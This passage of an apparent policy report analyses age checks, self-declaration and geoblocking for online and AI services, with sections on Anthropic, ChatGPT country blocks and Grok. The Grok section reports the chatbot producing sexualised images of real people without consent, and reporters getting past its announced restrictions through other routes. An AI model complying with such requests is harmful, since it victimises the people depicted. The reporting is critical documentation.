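But the table overstates what repetition alone achieves, because attempts at the same check are rarely independent. eSafety gives the example of Jo, a 15-year-old whose age is estimated as 16 or over by a face scan. A few weeks later Jo's father reports the account, and the platform asks for another check. Jo chooses the face scan again and passes again. The second pass gives the platform very little new evidence that Jo is old enough, because it comes from the same kind of scan of the same face. If the scans were independent, a restricted user with a 10%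 chance of passing each one would pass both only 1% of the time, so a second pass would be good evidence.

In the extreme case, 10% of restricted users have faces that always pass and the rest never pass, so ten attempts let through no more of them than one. An adult who looks young enough to fail every time needs a different kind of check. Attempts are closer to independent when the errors come from chance conditions such as poor light.

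If users learn from each failure, their next attempt has a better chance, and the true figure may be higher than 65%. A teenager might change the camera angle, then play a video of an older person in front of the lens, which McIlroy-Young says may work against some systems.

eSafety recommends a series of different checks to build confidence in a user's age, but this works only to the extent that the checks fail for different reasons. After a face scan, a second check that also relies on the user's face adds much less confidence than a bank record does.

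### Who bears the cost of each error

So far, one decision-maker has borne both *L* and *B*. In practice, the law makes the provider bear *L*, while the blocked user bears most of *B*. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and is worth $120 to an entitled user. If the provider blocks her, it loses $20 and she loses the other $100. Suppose also that the provider's expected penalty for serving a restricted user is $2,000, equal to the harm done.

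A provider that counts only its own $20 will block anyone who is more than 1% likely to be restricted. If it also counted her $100, the threshold would be 5.7%. At the service where 0.1% of users are restricted, flagged users are 1.8% likely to be restricted, so the provider blocks them all even though serving them would do less harm overall. Users on a free plan fare even worse, because the provider loses almost nothing by refusing them.

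Legal scholars noticed this problem long ago in websites that are liable for what their users post. *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Wu, 2011) argues that such a site will suppress more speech than the speakers would hold back. The site bears the liability for each post but gains little from it, since removing one comment hardly changes its advertising income. Daphne Keller, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, concludes from twenty years of these laws that platforms facing legal risk routinely err towards removal.

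Some advocates of liability reply that lost customers and bad publicity will discourage companies from blocking too much. Wu accepts that this may help but doubts it is enough, partly because users often have no meaningful choice of service. Competition will help even less where the same law binds every competitor.

Sanctions provide the clearest evidence, because the penalties can be enormous. In 2015 the French bank BNP Paribas forfeited more than $8.8 billion for sanctions violations. Smith and Poplin, who practise sanctions law, say that many banks now cut off clients who show any sign of risk, because the income from such a client is too small to justify the risk. In *Sanctions Overcompliance*, Verdier (2023) writes that firms often cannot estimate the risk of each transaction, so they assign rough estimates to whole categories based on proxies such as nationality or location. In this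 report's terms, they give everyone in a category the same *p*.

Verdier illustrates strict liability with FedEx, which the Commerce Department fined for delivering controlled items to prohibited destinations. FedEx objected that it carries millions of packages a day without knowing what is in them, but a federal appeals court upheld the department's strict liability standard. Verdier writes that in some cases the only practicable response may be to leave a market, so that thousands of innocent packages go undelivered to stop a few unlawful ones.

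Smith and Poplin argue that such caution weakens sanctions as a bargaining tool, because a promise to lift them is worth less if banks will stay away afterwards. Verdier is less sure that the caution is bad policy. He argues that precise rules can show evaders how to avoid them, and that some extra blocking may suit the government because sanctions often aim to hurt many people connected with a targeted state. He contrasts this with money-laundering checks, where blocking an innocent payment achieves nothing. Age checks are much more like money-laundering checks, since refusing an adult does not protect any child.

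Australia's experience shows that liability does not always lead to over-blocking. Platforms there face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face none, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age* page. Yet eSafety found no sign of widespread over-blocking in the first three months of the ban. In its survey of 898 parents, about 69% of those whose child had been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the ban said the child still had an account there. Parents most often explained this by saying that no age check had reached their child so far.

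This is probably because *L* was small for any one child. The Australian duty concerns a platform's systems and processes, so a platform does not breach it just by letting one 15-year-old through, but it loses a user with every account it closes. Providers have a strong reason to over-block when the law penalizes them heavily for each restricted user they serve. Under a duty to take reasonable steps, they may prefer to do as little as the regulator will accept.

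### Where the cost model fails

The threshold formula does not fit many legal duties, because it treats a penalty as a price that a provider may choose to pay. An operator in New York may not give a user the restricted features without checking her age, even if she is 99.9% likely to be over 18. It can weigh costs only when choosing among the permitted methods. An American company may not serve a sanctioned customer, even if his fees exceed the expected fine. A memo containing that calculation would be good evidence of wilfulness and could raise the penalty.

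The formula also leaves out how people respond to a check. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) argues that when accountants, underwriters and lawyers are liable for their clients' misconduct, they raise their prices to cover the risk, which may drive away only the law-abiding clients. An identity check can have a similar effect because it takes time and reduces privacy. An adult who wanted help with one letter may not bother, while someone with a strong reason to get in will put up with it.

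An average catch rate can hide this difference. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 restricted users at the first invented service are casual and the check catches 95% of them, but it catches only 45% of the other 10,000, who are determined. The overall rate is still 90%, but determined users make up 5,500 of the 10,000 misses. That may be tolerable for an age rule, because casual 15-year-olds are among the people the rule is meant to protect. It is much worse for an export restriction meant to keep a model from a foreign intelligence service, which will be among the determined users.

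## Taking the user's own statement

Self-attestation is the cheapest check on a user attribute and the easiest to get around. The provider asks about the attribute, or waits for the user to mention it, and accepts the answer without proof. A user may enter a birth date in a sign-up form or tick a box saying "I am 18 or over". She may make a contractual promise by accepting the terms of service, probably without reading them. She may also tell a chatbot, during a conversation about something else, that she is in tenth grade.

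### Evidence and blame

A provider can treat a user's statement as evidence of whether the user is restricted. It can also use it to shift blame to someone else if the statement turns out to be false.

*Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) records that Facebook's terms in 2011 included the promise "You will not use Facebook if you are under 13". The promise was poor evidence of age because users of any age had to make it to join. Its main function was to let Facebook close the account of anyone who broke it.

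The law limits how far a provider can shift liability to users who lie. The New York State Senate's text of S9051B voids any contract term that transfers an operator's liability to someone in exchange for access. An operator can still close the account of a teenager who lied about his age, but it cannot make his family pay the operator's $25,000 penalty. American courts also generally let minors back out of contracts, so a 15-year-old's promise that he is 18 gives the operator little legal protection. Under US sanctions law, a customer's false promise does not excuse the company that relied on it, although it may help show that the company was not reckless.

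### When lying pays

Let *G* be what a restricted user gains from access, *q* the chance that the provider catches his lie, and *F* everything he loses if it does, including the access itself. Lying pays when

*G* > *qF*

Suppose a 15-year-old values a year's use of an adult chatbot account at $60. If the provider catches him, he loses the account and saved conversations worth another $20, so *F* is $80. If the provider catches 10% of false birth dates, lying gains him $60 and costs him $8 on average. To make honesty the better choice, the provider would have to catch more than 75% of lies. If it still caught only 10%, it would need a penalty of more than $600, which no consumer service can realistically impose on a child.

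If he had no saved conversations, *F* would equal *G*, and no detection rate below 100% would deter him. The calculation also overstates the deterrent by assuming that the provider catches him at once. If it closes his account in November, he has already had access for most of the year.

A member of Facebook's advisory board, quoted by boyd and colleagues, said Facebook removed 20,000 underage users a day, or about 7.3 million a year, but they also cite a Consumer Reports estimate that 7.5 million American users were under 13. A child who lost an account could open another with a different birth date.

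People are more honest than the formula implies, since it assumes that everyone calculates whether to lie. In a survey by the Pew Research Center and its partners, which boyd and colleagues cite, 44% of online teenagers admitted having lied about their age to use a website or open an account. The rest had not lied or did not admit it. Self-attestation works mainly on honest users, and the wording of the question affects how many answer honestly. A 12-year-old who reads "You must be 13 to continue" knows what to type. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission advised sites to ask for age neutrally, then set a cookie (a small file in the browser) to stop a child from going back and changing the answer.

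The same inequality can favour honesty when the speaker has more to lose. Suppose a purchasing manager must certify that no sanctioned company owns her employer. A false certificate would gain the firm $50,000, but it has a 10% chance of being discovered, and the lawsuits and prosecution would then cost $2 million. The expected cost of lying is $200,000, so the firm does better to tell the truth or not apply. The certificate will not stop a foreign intelligence officer working from his own country. Neither the provider nor an American court can reach him, so *F* is little more than the inconvenience of opening another account.

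### Parents who help

Parents are the people most likely to catch a child's false birth date, but providers may not be able to rely on them to enforce an age limit, because some help their children get around it. In July 2011, boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. According to the parents, 19% of the 10-year-olds, 32% of the 11-year-olds and 55% of the 12-year-olds had Facebook accounts. Among parents who knew that their child had joined before turning 13, 68% had helped to create the account.

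Ignorance of the rule explains only part of this. Only 53% of parents thought that Facebook had a minimum age, and about a third of those thought it was only a recommendation. But among parents who had helped an underage child join, 90% knew there was a minimum. Overall, 78% said they would let their child break a service's age limit in some circumstances, most often for schoolwork or to keep in touch with family. Half said they would allow it only under supervision.

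Some 89% of the same parents thought Facebook should have a minimum age, and the average age they suggested was 14.9, above the actual limit of 13. Many seem to have wanted a strict rule for children in general but an exception for their own.

The researchers surveyed parents rather than children, using an opt-in online panel weighted to match the national population. Their figure for 12-year-olds is close to what Pew found by asking children directly, so the parents were probably well informed. The survey is old and covers one social network, and parents may feel differently about chatbots. Still, the finding is a serious problem for any age rule that relies on a typed birth date, because the adult expected to uphold the rule may enter a false date for the child.

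Facebook had little reason to object to users lying about their age because, as boyd and colleagues point out, the lie kept it from having the "actual knowledge" that would have triggered its duties under COPPA. They conclude that lawmakers should avoid age-based privacy rules. That goes further than their data, which show that this kind of check fails but cannot show that every kind would.

### Why New York believes only minors

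The interim age-check rules in S9051B let an operator rely on self-declaration only "if the user self-declares minor status". A 16-year-old can establish his age by stating it, but a 40-year-old cannot. The incentives explain this apparent unfairness to adults. Users who say they are minors lose features, so they have little reason to lie, while a teenager who wants those features has a reason to claim to be an adult.

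Suppose a service has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and asks everyone's age. Suppose also that 80% of the minors lie, and that one adult in a thousand claims to be a minor, through a typing mistake or as a joke.

| | Say they are adults | Say they are minors |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Adults | 899,100 | 900 |
| Share who are really minors | 8.2% | 95.7% |

Before the question, the chance that a user was a minor was 10%. If the user claims to be an adult, that chance falls only to 8.2%, so the operator has learned almost nothing, but if the user claims to be a minor, it rises to nearly 96%. American courts reason similarly when they admit some second-hand statements as evidence because nobody would have said something so damaging to their own interests unless they believed it.

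The rule is designed for cases where a teenager claims to be an adult. The operator is not allowed to rely on that claim, so the teenager has to pass a stronger check or go without the features.

An adult who poses as a minor is rarer. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes one case. In early 2026, testers for the American non-profit, which reviews media for families, set up Claude accounts under false ages to represent teenagers of 13 to 17. If an operator had believed them and restricted their accounts, the mistake would have been harmless. On a forum reserved for teenagers, however, an adult who claims to be 14 gains access to children, and that claim deserves no more trust than a 14-year-old's claim to be 30. New York can accept a user's claim to be a minor because a companion chatbot normally talks to one person at a time, and the version for minors offers less. It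 would be a bad mistake for a legislature to copy this rule for a service where children talk to one another.

The rule also works badly for jokes. Suppose a 34-year-old woman responds to a crude pun with "lol I'm literally 12". She may lose access as a result, but she did not know that when she typed it. A statement against the speaker's interest is credible only if the speaker means it and knows what they could lose by making it. Both conditions usually hold when someone fills in a sign-up form, but often neither holds in conversation. People also paste in pupils' essays, write dialogue for teenage characters and ask questions on behalf of their children.

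A 34-year-old who jokes to a chatbot that she is 12 cannot easily take the joke back. If the chatbot asks whether she is really 12, she will say that she is 34, but so will a 12-year-old who has realised his mistake. Because her correction would give her access, it is the kind of statement that New York does not treat as reliable. She will have to prove her age some other way. An operator breaks no rule by restricting an adult, so she bears the consequences of the misunderstanding.

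### Anthropic's search for minors

Anthropic requires Claude account holders to be at least 18. Gizmodo reports that the company announced in December 2025 that it would begin flagging users it suspected of being younger and would automatically deactivate their accounts. The most obvious ground for suspicion is a user writing "I'm 15". In April 2026, Anthropic said it was working with Persona, an identity-checking company, on a way for some users to prove their age.

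The Common Sense Media tests ran from January to February 25, 2026, after the announcement but before the Persona checks. Claude often asked testers their age before it discussed sensitive subjects, and treated them as teenagers if they dodged the question. This is a sensible default, since an adult loses little by answering. However, a tester's claim to be an adult could be stored in the profile that Claude kept of them, while evidence that a tester was a teenager did not carry over to a new chat. This favored statements that give access over those that restrict it, which is the reverse of New York's rule. Common Sense Media also found that testers kept their access even after giving substantial evidence that they were teenagers.

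The system has also flagged people who say they are not children. In *Help with age verification*, a May 2026 post on AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple devices, Seamus (2026) wrote that Anthropic had paused his account because it thought he was a child, and that the face check had repeatedly failed to determine his age. The link for proving his age would expire 28 days after May 8, and he expected to lose all his saved chats if he couldn't pass by then. One post cannot show how common such mistakes are, but it does show that they can be hard to correct when the provider no longer accepts the user's own statement.

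Anthropic's published totals don't settle the question either. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. But the totals cover bans for every reason, with no separate figure for age, and the reversals leave out wrongly banned users who never appealed.

Anthropic has started to rely less on what users say about their age. According to its *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, new laws in certain US states require app stores to verify users' ages and pass the information to developers. Anthropic blocks anyone the store identifies as under 18 from using Claude's mobile app.

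### Declarations for encryption software

In the 1990s, American websites faced a problem much like the one AI providers face now. The United States classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, but anyone in the world could try to download it. Websites responded by checking the user's network address and asking the user for a declaration.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) distributed PGP, a program for encrypting messages. *PGPfone Distribution Authorization Form for Canada* (Schiller, 1996) offered a related program for encrypting telephone calls. The page said that MIT distributed PGP only to US citizens in the United States and Canadian citizens in Canada, and users had to answer questions before it showed them where the software was. *Encryption Software Access*, another form for such downloads, asked whether the user and the computer were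 in the United States or Canada, whether the user was a citizen of either country or held a US green card, and whether the user knew the export rules. Users could answer yes to all three questions even if that was untrue.

The address check was meant to catch users who lied. In *Re: Why can't I get PGP from MIT* (Schiller, 1996), the site's maintainer explains that the server looked up the name of the user's computer and accepted it if it ended in .edu, .com, .mil, .gov, .us or .ca. It refused every .net and .org address that was not on a list of exceptions, including those of an internet provider in New Jersey. About 20 people a day wrote to ask the maintainer, who ran the site in his spare time, to add theirs. A company anywhere in the world could register a .com name, so a foreigner with a .com address who was willing to lie could still get through.

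Netscape, which made an early web browser, checked users' answers against one another. Green (1996), in *Re: "address verification databases"?*, quotes Peter Junger, a law professor whom Netscape's server refused after he gave his Cleveland address but typed New York's telephone area code. Green replied that the restricted version was already on the usual download sites outside the United States. The check had therefore stopped an American who made a typing error, even though foreigners could get the same browser without answering any questions. Unlike a downloaded browser, a hosted AI model depends on the provider to handle each request, so the provider can still cut off a user if it discovers a false declaration.

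The Bureau of Export Administration's rule *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (December 1996) treated putting encryption software online as an export unless the site took adequate precautions. The site had to check that every computer requesting the software was in the United States, tell the user about the export controls, and have the user acknowledge that they could not export the software without a licence. A site could take other precautions if the bureau approved them in writing.

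For encryption software, the rule defined an export as sending the software abroad or transferring it to a foreign embassy or affiliate in the United States. A French student in Boston could therefore download it, and users did not have to state their citizenship. The address check, not the acknowledgement, served as evidence of a user's location. The acknowledgement gave users notice and made it hard for them to claim ignorance later.

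A narrower form of self-declaration still applies to some encryption products. BIS's *Export of encryption source code and object code software* (2024) requires sites to check for foreign government addresses and to have each user acknowledge that the software is not for a government. The acknowledgement can be electronic if it creates a legal undertaking similar to a written one.

### *LICRA v. Yahoo!*

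In 2000, a French court considered using users' own declarations as evidence. The League Against Racism and Antisemitism (LICRA) and a Jewish students' union had sued Yahoo! because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Displaying such objects in France was a crime. Yahoo! replied that it had no technical means of keeping French users out, so the court appointed three experts: Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers.

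The County Court of Paris's *Interim Court Order* (2000) sets out the experts' estimate that about 70% of French home internet users could be recognised as French from their addresses. According to a French trade association, about 79% of connections through its members had recognisably French addresses, and those members served 87% of people who went online from home. The experts multiplied these figures to get 69% and rounded up. Most of the other users went online through multinational services such as AOL, whose French customers appeared to be in Virginia, or deliberately hid their addresses.

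Laurie and Wallon proposed asking users with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality "on honour". They estimated that this would raise the share of French users filtered out from 70%, using the address check alone, to close to 90%. About two thirds of the French users whom the address check missed would have to answer honestly. This seems optimistic for people searching for Nazi memorabilia, who would lose access by telling the truth. Cerf objected that users could lie about their location, and that some considered such questions an invasion of privacy. He accepted the 70% estimate but did not think locating users was a feasible basis for the filtering.

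The question was also about nationality, when the relevant attribute was location. The court said that a declaration of nationality amounted in effect to a declaration of geographical origin, but people are not always in their country of nationality. If both answered truthfully, a French citizen living in New York would lose access to the auctions and a German tourist in Paris would keep it.

The court nevertheless ordered Yahoo! to comply within three months or pay 100,000 francs a day. It also added a better check, which was to look at the buyer's delivery address. A buyer in Lyon can claim to be American, but if he gives an address in Ohio, he won't receive the goods unless someone there forwards them. The check did nothing about people who only wanted to look at the goods, and it can't be applied to a chatbot because nothing is shipped.

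### Where a statement is enough

The best argument for self-attestation is that honest users have to disclose little. An adult who types her birth year gives the provider no passport scan to lose in a data breach. People also learn from the question that a restriction exists, which matters because nearly half the parents in the boyd survey did not know that Facebook had a minimum age. A false answer gives the provider a clear reason to close the account later, and in an export case it could help a prosecutor show that the user knew the rules.

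A user's own statement is enough where the law penalises a provider only if it has actual knowledge, as COPPA does for general-audience services. It is also enough where a regulation lists it among the required precautions, as the encryption rules do, provided the site also does the address check. A signed certificate from a company with assets and a reputation to protect is useful evidence too, but because liability for sanctions violations is strict, the provider should still check the company's name and owners.

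A user's statement that they are an adult is not enough to unlock adult features under New York law, or pornography under United Kingdom law. A statement of citizenship would not have been enough for the June 2026 order either. The order covered every foreign national, and a question about citizenship would have excluded the honest Canadian engineer but not those who lied.

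## Blocking by location

Geoblocking means deciding whom to serve based on the network address that every request must carry so the provider can reply. The check can run on every request without asking the user anything. It costs the provider little more than self-attestation, and users cannot get past it just by lying, as they can when asked for a birth date.

### From an address to a refusal

Suppose a woman in Turin opens a chatbot whose provider does not serve Italy. The provider looks up her IP address, which belongs to an Italian internet company, in a geolocation database, usually one bought from a specialist firm such as MaxMind or IPinfo. The database assigns each range of IP addresses a single location, typically a country, region and city. The provider may compare that location with the country of her payment card, her phone number's country code, or her phone's GPS location if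 she has agreed to share it. Its software then checks the result against a table of rules and refuses the request because Italy is blocked.

Providers need a policy for cases where location signals conflict. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) report in *Where there's a will there's a way* that OpenAI required early ChatGPT users to have both a network address and a phone number from a permitted country. Requiring both makes evasion harder, but it shuts out someone who has moved from a blocked country to a permitted one and kept her old number. Accepting either one would let her in, along with anyone who can borrow a phone number from a permitted country.

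A block can fail even when the database is right. The rule table may contain legal errors, or the provider may apply the block to its website and forget its app.

### Country and state accuracy

IP address databases are now very good at identifying a user's country. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 37,302 observations from measuring devices and schools in 175 countries, whose locations they already knew. Each database chose the wrong country less than 1% of the time. In the Yahoo! case in 2000, the court's experts thought IP addresses could identify only about 70% of French users.

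The comparison makes the modern databases look somewhat better than they are. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in several places, since these probably belonged to VPNs or shared networks. The 1% figure therefore applies only to users who don't hide their location and who share their address with few or no others.

Country errors also cluster. Two of the databases each placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. A service open only to users in the United States would have admitted all of them, and trying again would not have changed the result. *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) examined addresses whose listed locations already looked suspicious. Among those it corrected, about 30% had been in the wrong country, and the databases had put too many in Britain, France and Germany and too few in China. These results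 suggest that some errors would let users in China past a block on that country, though they don't measure the overall error rate.

The databases are less reliable for US states. Nabi and colleagues give no error rate by state, but they found that in the Americas each database placed between 8% and 22% of observations more than 100 km from their true position. How much this matters depends on the state. An error of 100 km in the middle of Texas usually still places the user in Texas, but a much smaller error can place a Manhattan user in New Jersey.

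Phones are harder to locate than home connections. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed networks and 179 to 207 km on mobile ones, partly because a mobile company may use one range of IP addresses across a whole region. Most of the mobile observations came from schools in poorer countries, so the error may be smaller for American phones. But even an error of 130 km could make a user in New York City appear to be in Philadelphia.

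Paying for a better database helps little. IP2Location's commercial product had a median error of 17 km, compared with 19 km for its free one, and the two were equally poor on mobile networks. Providers also cannot easily tell which results to distrust. MaxMind publishes a radius around each estimate to indicate its precision, but 51% of the true positions were outside that radius.

Some of these errors depend on which firm supplies the provider's location data. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which tested databases on network servers, found that MaxMind and DB-IP differed in how their results for the United States compared with those for Germany. A provider that changes supplier may therefore start refusing different people, even though their locations haven't changed.

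### Leaving one state

In 2025 Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the law covers therapy services offered "to the public in this State", including those delivered through AI. Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, responded by blocking users in Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy* reports that the app blocked people in the state when they tried to set up a profile and showed them a message urging them to email their legislators. According to Fortune (2025), Ash complained in the message that the law had banned apps like it while leaving unregulated chatbots free to operate.

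Blocking Illinois may well be the sensible choice for a small company. The state has nearly 4% of the American population, and losing that share of the market can cost less than redesigning the product or fighting the state in court. But the company has to determine which users are in Illinois, which is harder than determining which are in the United States.

Suppose a therapy app has a million American users, 37,000 of them in Illinois. If its location database places 10% of the Illinois users in other states, the app still serves 3,700 people it meant to block. If the database also places 0.5% of the other users in Illinois, the app wrongly blocks 4,815 people, about one in eight of everyone it blocks. These error rates are invented, but every state has many more people outside it than inside, so even a low error rate among outsiders can block many people wrongly.

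Errors would mainly affect particular groups. Hammond, Indiana, borders Chicago, and a phone company may well use one range of IP addresses for both, so the app could wrongly block people in Hammond. If a firm sends all its staff's traffic through a data centre in Chicago, its Denver office will appear to be in Illinois and could be blocked too. Roaming phones often connect through their home network, so a tourist from Toronto may appear to be in Canada while she is in Chicago, and the app would then serve her when it should block her.

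Whether blocking a traveller is over-blocking depends on the rule. An Indiana resident visiting Chicago for the weekend is arguably part of the public in Illinois, so a block that applies only during her visit is working properly. If the app used billing addresses instead, it would serve her in Chicago and refuse an Illinois resident on holiday in Florida.

A phone's GPS location would settle most of these cases. But people would have to give a therapy app their exact location to prove they are not in Illinois, and some would reasonably refuse.

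### Closing a whole country

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish lists of the countries they serve. When Bao and colleagues wrote in 2024, OpenAI's list did not include China, Russia or Iran, and Google's Gemini was unavailable in the same countries. In July 2024 OpenAI took further steps against users in unsupported countries after it kept detecting API traffic from China.

A government can also block a service, usually by ordering internet companies to stop carrying traffic to it. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026. Such a block does not need the provider's cooperation. It also does not need a geolocation database, because a Malaysian internet company already knows that its customers are in Malaysia. But it is less precise, because internet companies can generally cut off a whole website but cannot see inside an encrypted conversation to stop one kind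 of image. In China, both OpenAI and the government block access to ChatGPT, so a researcher in Shanghai who uses it has got past both blocks.

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against OpenAI over its handling of personal data, and OpenAI itself then closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. The suspension began at the start of April and ended on April 28, after the company had responded to the authority's concerns. It applied only to ChatGPT, so GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working.

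### Use despite the blocks

Two groups of researchers have tried to measure what blocked users do. Bao and colleagues looked for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained software to tell the originals from the polished versions, which used words such as "delve" and "intricate" more often. They then ran the software on later preprints and compared countries where OpenAI offered ChatGPT with countries where it did not. For the first ten weeks after its release, ChatGPT was the only major chatbot of its kind open to the public.

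| Preprints | Difference in the first ten weeks | Difference over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | None | 7.9 points higher |
| Mainly computing, mathematics and physics | 2.1 points lower (not significant) | 2.2 points higher |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language | 0.7 points lower (not significant) | 2.2 points higher |

The differences are in percentage points, and "higher" means more apparent use where ChatGPT was unavailable. By August 2023, the software flagged about 22% of preprints from China for apparent ChatGPT use, and 11% of those from countries where ChatGPT was available. It flagged 2% to 4.5% of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms cannot explain the 22%. The first major Chinese chatbot did not open to the public until the end of August 2023.

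Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science. There is good evidence that many Chinese scientists used ChatGPT, or something very like it, despite the blocks. The evidence is weaker on whether the blocks reduced use at all, because that depends on how many scientists would have used it without them. Bao and colleagues try to address this by comparing blocked and unblocked countries within Asia, since South Korean chemists, for example, also have to publish in a second language. But more than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, so the study mostly compares China with everyone else, and Chinese scientists may have wanted English editing more than Korean scientists did. Some may also have paid editors abroad who used ChatGPT.

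Scientists are also unusually motivated and skilled, so a block that fails to stop them may still stop many casual users. Bao and colleagues cite work on digital piracy that suggests restrictions can discourage such users even when committed ones carry on.

The Italian ban allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses other EU countries to estimate what Italians would have done without the ban. On Google's index, where 100 is the peak for the period, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on April 3, the first working day of the ban, and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of one part of Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, was about 9% higher than expected, while use of its standard connections hardly changed.

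These figures show that people looked for a way around the ban very quickly, but not how many found one. People who search for a VPN may not go on to use one, and Tor has few users to begin with. Bao and colleagues did not count the scientists who tried and gave up, so neither study gives the share of blocked users who got through.

Programmers' output is an even less direct measure. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. They attributed the recovery to users getting round the ban. People still quote the 50% figure, but it measured only the chance that a developer with a listed employer would release a new version of some software. Their 2024 paper replaced it. Using data on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site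 where programmers store and share code, they found no significant effect on output overall and a small rise among less experienced users. *Beyond Code* (2025), by contrast, found that productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban.

Even if the studies agreed, steady output would not prove that the programmers evaded the ban. They might instead have switched to Copilot or not needed ChatGPT much in April 2023.

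### Grok's geoblock

A provider can also keep a service open in a country but block one capability there. X, Musk's social network, tried this with Grok in January 2026. People could use Grok through its X account, which replied publicly to requests, a chat window inside X, Grok's own website, or a separate app. How well the block worked depended more on the number of these routes than on the accuracy of any location database.

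In late December 2025, X users began sending the Grok account large numbers of requests to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

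X first limited image editing to paying subscribers. TechSpot found that this blocked free users only when they asked in a public reply to Grok. Free users could still edit images elsewhere on X, and nothing had changed in the separate Grok app.

On January 14 X announced further restrictions. It barred the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide, and limited the account's other image features to subscribers. It also announced a geoblock. In places where the law forbade such images, including the United Kingdom, nobody would be able to generate pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing through the Grok account or through Grok inside X. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the statement did not mention Grok's own website.

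Reporters found gaps within a day. The Associated Press confirmed on January 15 that free users could still edit images with a button on X, on Grok's website and in its app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* found signs of new safeguards on X by January 13 or 14, but the website and the app produced far more explicit images than X did, including full nudity. WIRED reporters used free accounts on the website in Britain and the United States to remove the clothing from pictures of two men (*Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed*). In Britain, the app first asked for the user's year of birth, which is only self-attestation.

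None of these reports traces a failure to a misread location. The ban on editing applied worldwide, so location cannot explain why an editing button still worked. The announced geoblock did not cover the website or the app. WIRED's British test is the most telling, because X had said it was blocking such images in Britain, and the website still produced them there. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a later test by The Verge in which Grok undressed a male reporter even in the chat window on X. That looks like a fault in the filter that decides which images to refuse. Testing the geoblock itself would require requesting a forbidden image through Grok on X from a listed country and establishing what location X had assigned to the request.

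The geoblock would have been flawed even if it were perfectly accurate, because it depended on the location of the person asking for the image, and the person harmed might be anywhere. A man in a country with no relevant law could make a picture of a woman in Leeds and post it on X for her colleagues to see. The worldwide editing ban was much better suited to that harm, though it worked only where X applied it.

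The places "where it's illegal" also changed. In Britain it was already an offence to share an intimate image of an adult without consent, but creating or requesting one became an offence only on February 6, three weeks after X's announcement. Someone at the company has to update the rule table whenever the law changes in a country on it.

Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. California announced one on January 14, the European Commission followed on January 26, and Britain's data protection regulator on February 3. The same day, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which X's geoblock had also left out. The Online Safety Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another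 on the service. Pornographic images require an age check, so Ofcom was still considering a case on that ground.

In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see pornography on X, and X had fixed this. Ofcom has made no finding on the Grok images. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet companies block the site.

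Social Media Today reports that Reuters could still get Grok to make fake nudes in early February, and that WIRED found dozens of links to sexualised images and videos on Grok's website months later. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) adds that Grok complied in Reuters' tests even when told that the subject had not consented.

The European investigation was still undecided in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle argues that existing law should have been enough. X must assess the risks of its service every year, and none of its three reports mentioned Grok. She wants the Commission to rule that a platform's risk assessment must cover any service built into the platform. That would address the failure the reporters found, since X would have to account for each version of Grok that is part of its service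 or closely tied to it.

### A rule about nationality

If Anthropic had responded to the June 2026 order against foreign nationals by serving only American addresses, it would have shut out most foreign nationals, because most live abroad. But it would also have refused an American teacher living in Ottawa and continued to serve a Canadian engineer in Seattle.

A better database would not help, since both of them are where their addresses suggest. Under a duty to take reasonable steps, a provider might argue that a geoblock admitting only American addresses at least removes most of the restricted users. The June order ruled out that argument because it expressly included foreign nationals inside the United States.

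### Models that users can download

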